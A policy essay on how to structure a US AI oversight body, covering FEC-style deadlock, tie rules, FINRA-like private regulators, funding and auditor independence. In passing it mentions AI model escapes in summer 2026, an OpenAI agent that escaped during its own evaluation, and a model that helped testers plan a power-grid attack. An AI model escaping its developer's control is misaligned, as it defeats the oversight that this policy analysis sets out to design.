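The FEC has six seats, no more than three for either party, and needs four votes to make rules, give formal advice or approve enforcement. Neither party can therefore punish the other on its own. That is a sensible precaution for an agency that investigates politicians, but it makes deadlock easy.

Adav Noti, the commission's former general counsel, says it often deadlocked even with all its members. He told Michigan Public (2025) that even then it "was not accomplishing very much of any value." Noti now runs a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, so he has reason to see deadlock as failure. But deadlock might also protect candidates from weak accusations.

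Losing its quorum has damaged the Federal Election Commission (FEC) more than deadlock has. In early 2025 a Republican commissioner resigned and Trump fired a Democrat, who contested the dismissal. Another Republican's departure then left the commission one member short of a quorum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2025) records that a fourth member left in October. The president dismissed only one of the four, so even strong legal protection from removal would not have preserved the quorum.

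Trump named no replacements for more than nine months. Meanwhile, the FEC could not open investigations, issue fines or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited figures from the commission's acting chair showing that stalled enforcement cases nearly doubled in a year, from 154 to 307.

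During the 2026 midterm campaign, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had only two members, both Democrats, and could do almost nothing. On 1 December, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican nominees. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that nearly a third of the backlogged cases are close to a five-year legal time limit, so some may expire before anyone decides them.

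Shana Broussard, the acting chair, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that the commission should ideally have six members, "but we'll take four". With four, it could work again, but each member could veto any decision that needs four votes.

An AI board with the same rules could fail in the same way. A law could reduce the risk by letting members stay until a successor arrives, as FEC members may, and by naming deputies from each party in advance to fill sudden vacancies. The FEC's experience suggests that letting members stay is not enough, because they can still leave. Naming deputies offers only partial protection if the president can dismiss them too.

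### When an AI board splits three to three

Suppose Congress creates a six-member AI board with three members from each party and requires four votes for any decision. A developer wants to release a model that did well in most tests but sometimes helped testers plan an attack on a power grid. Three members think the safeguards are good enough and three do not.

If developers may release models unless the board blocks them, the three members who want to stop this model need a fourth vote. They don't have it, so the developer releases the model. If developers need the board's approval first, the three members who favour release need the fourth vote, and without it the model stays off the market. The members, evidence and votes are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the default, meaning what happens when the board does not act.

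Congress could write other rules for a tie:

| Rule | Result of a 3–3 split | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed unless four members block it | The developer releases the model | Members who favour release |
| Release barred unless four members approve it | The model stays off the market | Members who favour holding it back |
| The chair breaks ties | The chair's side wins | Whoever chooses the chair |
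| The testers' finding stands unless four members overrule it | The finding takes effect | Whoever appoints the testers and sets the tests |

A chair's casting vote prevents deadlock but removes most of the balance between the parties. If the president picks the chair, the president's party can win every party-line vote with three of the six seats. Rotating the chair between the parties would be fairer over time, but developers might then wait for a friendlier chair before submitting a model.

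Relying on the testers' finding looks better, because members would need support from both parties to reject the technical evidence. Congress has used similar arrangements before. Once the president approved a commission's list of military bases to close, the list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, which it never did. The US International Trade Commission also has an even number of members, and in cases about unfairly cheap imports, the law treats a tie as a finding that the imports harm American industry.

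AI testers may not be able to give the board a clear finding. They can report that a model helped with a simulated attack in 12 of 100 attempts, but somebody still has to decide whether 12 is too many. Board members have less opportunity to favour a company if they set the limit before they know whose model will exceed it. If the testers set the limit themselves, the parties may instead fight over who appoints them.

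A temporary hold might suit urgent cases. A serious finding could delay a release for 30 days, after which the developer could go ahead unless four members voted to extend the delay. That would give the board time to examine the evidence without letting three members block a model forever. But the developer could still release the model if the board stayed deadlocked, so a temporary hold would be a poor choice for models that could do irreversible damage.

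### How the 9/11 Commission agreed

The 9/11 Commission had ten members, five from each party, and its final report in July 2004 was unanimous. The president chose the chair, Thomas Kean, a Republican and former governor of New Jersey. Democratic leaders in Congress chose the vice chair, Lee Hamilton, a Democrat and former representative from Indiana. Party leaders in Congress chose the rest.

Several choices made agreement easier. Kean treated Hamilton as an equal partner, and the two usually appeared in public together. They hired a single staff instead of one for each party. Subpoenas required either both leaders' consent or six votes, so neither party could issue them alone. Before arguing over remedies, the commissioners worked out a detailed account of what had happened. They also largely avoided blaming individual officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations, which probably helped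 produce unanimity but left some readers feeling that nobody had answered for the failures.

Within five months Congress passed a law creating a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, two of the commission's main proposals. A second law in 2007 adopted more of its proposals. Congress was much less willing to reform itself. It mostly ignored the commission's proposal to reduce the number of committees overseeing intelligence and domestic security, which would have taken power from some legislators. In December 2005 the former commissioners graded the government's progress on 41 items and gave 12 Ds and five Fs.

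Still, this is a strong record for a body that could only make recommendations. The commission had advantages that an AI board might lack. The attacks had already happened, victims' families pressed both parties for answers, and the commission closed after reporting. The law also barred serving government officials from being members. Baird's proposed AI commission would include sitting congressional leaders, who could help turn its advice into law but would have more to lose by disagreeing with their party.

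Giving each party half the seats does not make them willing to cooperate. In 2021 the House passed a bill to create a commission on the 6 January attack on the Capitol. Like the 9/11 Commission, it would have had ten members, five chosen by each party. But many Republicans expected its findings to hurt their party. Most Republican senators opposed the bill, and it failed to get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

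### Does AI divide the parties?

Concern about AI is common in both parties. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

The parties differ more over whom to trust. In another 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans controlled the White House at the time, so part of this gap may reverse when a Democrat becomes president. All these surveys came before the government's interventions and the model escapes of summer 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

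If views on AI risk continue to cut across party lines, an evenly split board should deadlock less often than the FEC. But party balance would also do less to ensure a range of views. Three Republicans and three Democrats could all favor rapid development, or all want to slow it down. Congress would need to consider nominees' views on AI, or their technical experience, as well as their party.

AI oversight could quickly become more partisan. Devins and Lewis observe that commissions divide most on issues that attract a lot of public attention, and some AI questions are already partisan. The dispute over "woke AI", for example, is about model outputs on politics and identity. A board that had to judge political bias as well as the risk of cyberattacks could bring that dispute into its safety decisions, so Congress would do better to leave political bias out of the board's job.

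If members began voting in party blocs, the rule for ties would decide every evenly split vote, and each party would want the rule that favored it. The parties can probably agree on a rule more easily now, while neither can be sure which one will favor it.

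## Would a privately governed standards body be more independent?

A privately governed standards body could be more independent of the president than any federal agency when it writes standards and tests models. It would lose much of that independence if it could also punish developers or block releases, because the Constitution requires public officials to control such decisions, and the president controls those officials. It would also start out less independent of the companies than an agency would, because they would usually hold some of its seats and pay for its staff.

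The case for a private body starts from *Slaughter*, the June ruling that lets presidents dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) reviews several current plans, including Bernie Sanders's Cabinet department and the office with blocking power that Senate majority leader John Thune wants. He writes that each plan ultimately depends on an official whom the president can fire. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026), a recent Harvard Law School graduate, argues that since no supervising agency can now be independent, independence has to come from a private board whose members the president cannot remove.

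### How FINRA works

Most of these plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit company that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

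Membership is compulsory. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) writes that more than 3,000 firms belong and that none of them could trade securities without joining. A firm that dislikes a strict rule therefore can't escape it by leaving, and its competitors must follow the same rule. Thomas thinks this is the feature AI needs most. He notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models partly because its rivals had made no similar promise.

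FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business for good. A firm that objects can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

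According to Thomas, the board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent one.

FINRA's public seats exist in large part because of a scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers and had not stopped them. The SEC then insisted that the predecessor include more outsiders in its governance.

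Complaints about leniency continue even with a public majority. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites former FINRA enforcement chief Brad Bennett, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. The consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA labelled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but a count of zero is still hard to explain without leniency.

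### From Hassabis's essay to a stalled order

The best-known AI version is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July 2026. It proposes a standards body that the US government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body access to their models for testing, for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would consult developers on its early tests but later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger were great enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

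Hassabis told Axios that he wants most of the board to be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He imagines a board that includes winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, and people from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

Google had released its own version, called FARO, in June. According to Thomas, it adopts FINRA's structure and describes a future in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

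Hassabis's plan won support from people who often disagree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, was less enthusiastic. According to Kahn, he told reporters that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. The companies' support makes the plan easier to carry out, but it may also mean that they don't expect the body to constrain them much.

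Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). The new regulator would answer to the SEC, and Silicon Valley and Wall Street would help set its standards. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, which did not specify what the tests would cover, who would pay or exactly what the SEC would do.

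The plan then lost momentum. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Trump by phone that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, according to a Business Insider report relayed in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). By early September the White House was weighing two models, both of which industry would have run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

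On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his AI czar. He promised an AI adviser and an AI force instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The Accord followed four days later and did not set up a common standards body.

### Thomas's design

Thomas has worked out the institutional details that Hassabis and the Treasury left vague. His SRO would cover every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Only a handful of models now reach that level. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes, and established developers could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

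Member developers would elect the industry governors. In April, Thomas suggested one seat for each firm, but by July he thought elected governors would find it harder to push a rule that helped a single company. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

An independent governor would reach the board in four steps:

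1. A nominating committee, most of whose members are independent, puts forward a candidate.
2. A majority of the industry governors approves.
3. A majority of the sitting independent governors approves.
4. The supervisor may veto the choice but does not have to confirm it.

For example, a board might have eight independent governors and six from industry, and require a candidate to win five votes from the first group and four from the second. As intended, the companies could not install an ally without help from the independents. But three industry governors could block anyone known for being strict. Thomas hopes for governors who resemble activist investors more than eminent academics, but such candidates seem the least likely to win votes from those they would oversee.

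The supervisor would be a new agency inside the Commerce Department, built around CAISSI's testing staff. It would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. It could also require the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas thinks that without this power, the SRO would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

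Enforcement would work mostly through inspection. Inspectors, separate from the engineers who design the tests, would review everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a developer would also have to pass, so the rules would cover systems like the OpenAI agent that escaped during the company's own evaluation. Disputes would usually end in a settlement that fixed the problem. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

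Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding, faster procedures and very high salaries. He replies that Congress has never done so, whereas it has given them to SROs several times.

### An accounting board for AI

Gadinis would give a private body much less to do. He observes that leading developers already publish safety frameworks, run internal reviews and let some outsiders test models before release. But they lack a common written standard and independent auditors who check each company against it.

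Gadinis uses accounting as his model. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it was what he calls a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it and separated the people who wrote the standards from the industry that paid for them. Members became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.

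In 2009 the foundation added a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who choose the standards board's members. Gadinis describes this as its one power and calls it, loosely, a veto over who sits on the standards board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, while the United States relies on a similar private board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

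The accountants became independent because a public authority held back something they wanted, not out of principle. A government could do the same with AI by refusing to recognise a developer-run standard in its laws or purchasing until the developers gave up control of the board.

But politics has influenced the accounting boards. In October 2008, with banks reporting huge losses, European officials threatened to change the international standards on their own. The international board quickly let banks reclassify some assets so that falling market prices would reduce their reported profits less, and it skipped its usual public consultation. American legislators berated the head of the US board at a hearing the following March, and that board loosened its own rules within weeks. There was a respectable argument for both changes, since prices in a panic can be a poor guide to value. Even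 so, politicians who could not fire any board members got what they wanted just by threatening to stop using the standards.

### Could the president fire a private board?

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to police auditors. The statute declared it a private nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. The SEC chose its members and could remove them only for serious failings.

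Although the board is called private, the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), as both sides agreed it was. The Court struck down the members' protection from removal because the president could remove them only through SEC commissioners, who were supposedly protected too. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will. It removed the chair in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, and the next chair resigned in 2025 at the request of Trump's SEC chairman.

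An earlier case, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), gives a rough test for when a corporation belongs to the government. An artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for rejecting his political billboard. Under the law that created it, Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court still held it to the First Amendment, because Congress had set up the corporation by special law to pursue public goals and the government had permanently kept the power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015, the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental for questions about the separation of powers.

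Thomas's board would probably count as private under this test, since the government would not permanently choose most of the governors. Its private status would be somewhat less certain if Congress named the first independent governors, which is one option he suggests. FINRA has a stronger claim to being private. Congress did not create it, and in 2010 the Court contrasted self-regulators of this kind with the audit board, which it called "Government-created, Government-appointed".

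An AI law could follow FINRA's route by setting general conditions and letting an existing private association apply. In April Thomas proposed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most leading developers, for this role. That would be safer legally, but it would start with an organization the companies already run. Zuckerberg assumed in his request to Trump that the White House would choose the board's first members. Such a board would be easier to challenge and less independent from the start.

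After a hearing, the SEC can remove a FINRA governor who wilfully breaks securities law or abuses the position. If a court decided that FINRA's governors were federal officers, *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Slaughter* would make such limits on removal very hard to defend.

### What a private regulator may not do

A board that stays private faces a different obstacle, the private nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from giving government power to private parties without public control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set binding wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let coal producers help propose minimum prices, because a public commission made the decision. A private body can therefore help regulate as long as it remains under the authority of government officials.

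Courts have not settled how subordinate a private regulator must be to the government agency that supervises it. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority that regulates horse racing because its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission, could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. Appeals courts then disagreed over whether the authority could enforce the rules itself, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to them without deciding the question.

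In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit concluded in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. According to an August 2026 Cato Institute analysis, the ruling matters for AI because expulsion from FINRA can end a firm's business, and losing a private body's certificate could do similar damage to an AI developer. If developers needed the certificate to release a model, one that lost it could forfeit billions of dollars and its place in the market.

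A private AI board could write tests, run them and recommend that a model stay off the market, but a public agency would almost certainly have to confirm any order to block it. That step would slow the response in an emergency. Cato's analysis points out that such a body may be unconstitutional if the government has too little control over it, but that enough control brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

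Together, the court rulings on removal and delegation leave little room for a board to be independent of the president. If the government controls the board, the president can probably dismiss its members. If it does not, the board's binding decisions need approval from officials whom the president can dismiss.

### How politics comes back through the supervisor

The history of securities regulation suggests that the supervisor's role would grow. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted stock exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and rewrite the exchanges' rules.

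A president who wanted to control Thomas's SRO could act through the Commerce Department, which could reject the SRO's rules, write replacements, refuse its budget and repeatedly veto new governors. Thomas would restrain the department by limiting the subjects on which it could edit rules and by requiring public comment, written reasons and court review. These safeguards would make interference slower and more visible, but a determined administration could still interfere.

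The White House could also bypass the board and pressure developers directly. No standards body could have stopped June's export controls on Anthropic. A company that feared the same treatment might nominate board candidates the White House liked.

A private board would help most by protecting the engineers' findings from political pressure. Suppose the engineers find a model dangerous, and the president wants it released anyway. At CAISSI, a superior could tell the testers to soften their report, or replace a director who refused. Engineers at a private board would not work for that superior. The Commerce Secretary could still overrule them, but only after they had put the finding in writing. For this to work, the law would need to let the board publish its results before the Secretary decided.

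The Cato Institute's analysis recommends several small private bodies instead of one. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISSI would set a common minimum for all of them, and any decision to punish a developer or suspend a model would be made by an agency or need its prompt approval. This would divide technical judgement among several bodies and keep coercive power with the government. But it would not reduce presidential control, because the president can dismiss the heads of all these agencies.

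### Capture and legitimacy

Independence from the president would not help much if the companies took control instead. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three technology-policy experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that a majority of independent governors is enough to prevent this. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, since a governor with no ties to a developer today may be hoping for a consulting contract from one in two years.

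The proposal would split the work among three groups. Neutral experts who take no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would help build shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would then run the evaluations, perhaps pairing RAND's knowledge of national security with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The split makes capture harder, because a developer would have to influence several institutions instead of one board. It also creates more opportunities for disagreement and delay.

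Thomas answers the charge of capture by arguing that every regulator faces this danger and that technology companies already shape policy through lobbying the public cannot see. He adds that a dozen members are easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000. He also expects competition to help, since each developer will want its rivals scrutinised.

The last reply works when a rule would hurt some developers more than others, but it fails when they all want the same thing, such as lighter testing for everyone. The Nasdaq dealers were competitors too, and it took two outside economists to notice what they were doing. Steele (2026) worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That is probably true of fees and paperwork, but less so of a testing queue in which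 a newcomer's first model waits behind its rivals' models.

Even if a private board were honest, people might not accept it as legitimate. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of an industry-funded American body. They also think the public would distrust testers who looked only at what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

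Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers need to make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the Accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) is more accommodating. It recommends accepting the standards body that AI executives pitched to world leaders in June, provided that government and civil society take part and that somebody can enforce the result.

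Some conservatives have disliked self-regulators for the opposite reason, that they put government power in private hands. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the outlet published a case for abolishing them a year earlier, as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article still argues that a FINRA for AI may be the best option, because the technology moves much faster than federal rulemaking.

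Every power that makes an SRO's government supervisor a better check on the board also gives the president more control over the board, though defenders can argue that the supervisor makes the SRO accountable to the public. Broadening the board's work to jobs and inequality, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, might win public trust but would add subjects the parties already disagree on. The problem is smallest for a private board that only tests models and publishes the results, because an elected president would still have to answer for the decision to allow or block a release.

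## Who should pay for it?

Developers should probably pay most of the body's costs, through a compulsory charge set by Congress. Company money does the most harm when a company can decide whether to pay, how much to pay, or which examiner gets the work, and this charge would remove those choices. Politicians can still pressure the body in other ways, though, and each of the five main sources of money gives someone influence over it.

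| Source of money | Who could squeeze the body | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Congress and the White House | Cuts after an unwelcome finding, closure during a shutdown |
| Fees on developers, set by law | Developers, whenever the law needs renewing | Deadlines and priorities that suit the companies |
| Voluntary company money | Any large donor, at any time | Caution about upsetting donors |
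| Levy on computing | Cloud companies lobbying over the rate | Income that rises and falls with the industry |
| Endowment or standing fund | The body's own head, or a later Congress | Less outside pressure, but less scrutiny too |

### What $100 million a year buys

Appropriations, the sums that Congress votes each year, keep the body answerable to elected politicians, and nobody can accuse it of depending on the companies for money. But Congress can withdraw them quickly, as it did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in one budget round. A dispute about something else can also stop the work. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the 30 days that testers may get with a new model under Trump's June order.

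The main offer of public money so far is in a U.S. House of Representatives draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026). It would authorise $100 million for the Commerce Department's testing centre in each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress could later provide less.

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a very good AI engineer. At that price, $100 million pays for 100 engineers for a year and leaves nothing for computing, offices, security or lawyers. If the centre set aside $40 million for those, it could afford 60 engineers.

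The centre could not pay that much. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a special power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the draft caps their pay at the Vice President's statutory salary, a little under $300,000. At the cap, $60 million would cover about 200 people, though the experts the centre needs might not accept that salary.

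The body's budget would go further if developers gave it free access to their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should let outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks without charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An American law could require the same.

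For the industry, $100 million is very little. In November, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, the centre's whole budget would equal about 0.15% of one developer's annual revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but the companies could very likely still afford a much larger body.

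The House draft would let the centre's director charge fees to licensed auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs. They would go into a separate Treasury account, which the director could spend from without another vote in Congress. That provision is unusually generous, since many federal agencies that collect fees, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still need Congress to approve their spending each year.

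### What fees did to drug review

The best-studied fees of this kind are those that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients with AIDS were complaining that the agency took too long to review new medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire more reviewers.

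GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

The dispute is over whether faster approval let more unsafe drugs onto the market. GAO found that about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be chance.

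In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that those drugs had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected some of it but stood by their main conclusion. However, Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000.

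The fees seem to have done more good than harm, and the suspicious pattern points to the deadlines more than to the source of the money. But the companies helped shape those deadlines. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, so it can hardly let the talks fail. This gives the industry as a whole bargaining power, though no single company can punish the agency for rejecting a drug.

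For the first ten years, Congress also barred the FDA from spending the fees on watching for problems in drugs already on sale, and it did not fully lift this limit until 2007. By then Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a painkiller that had been on the market for five years and raised the risk of heart attacks. An AI law that reserved fees for tests before release could leave the body just as short of money for investigating models after release.

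The House draft avoids that restriction but has a worse renewal problem. The section that creates the centre and its fees expires after three years, so developers could wait for it to lapse instead of campaigning for repeal.

### When the customer picks the judge

A learner driver pays for a driving test but cannot shop around for a lenient examiner. Drug companies likewise must pay the FDA and cannot take an application to a rival agency. Before 2008, by contrast, bond issuers paid for their credit ratings and could choose which agency rated them.

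A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid the rating agencies, but then the agencies began to charge the companies and banks whose debt they rated. A bank that packaged home loans into securities could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and then hire the one that gave the most favourable opinion. A handful of banks brought in most of this business, so an agency that was too strict could lose a lot of it.

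A Senate investigation found in 2011 that the credit rating agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the top ratings they gave to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007. Payment by issuers was one cause, but the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Their ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better, even though issuers paid for those too.

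There is narrower evidence that who paid affected the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this type. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Nguyen and colleagues call these ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

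### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues then tested what happens when companies can't choose their own auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, sample the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

Under the rules, auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They may not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they can lose their licence for false reports. But plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

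The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
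- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

Late in the second year the same engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
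| The same readings according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but back-checks found that 59% broke it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

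The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the reduction comes from a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

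This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or had a plant's power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. Still, the experiment was randomised, with physical measurements on both sides, and is much stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits.

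### What it means for AI auditors

The system that failed in Gujarat had most of the safeguards that Congress is considering for AI. The House draft provides for licences that auditors can lose for poor work, conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure of auditors' funding. But it also requires each large developer to "retain" its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds the same flaw across the leading plans, including the FRONTIER Act. The six companies that signed the Accord are choosing their auditors this month under even fewer rules.

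NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recorded warnings in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) that companies can capture the auditors they hire, and it favoured more federal support for independent testing.

Supporters of licensed verifiers have a reasonable case for letting developers choose among them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, describes a competitive market in which government sets the safety outcomes and expert organisations check whether AI models meet them. Official tests in this field go out of date quickly, and competition could keep methods current. But the auditors in Gujarat competed mostly on price. A commentator from the audit business likewise argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need protection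 from careless ones who undercut them.

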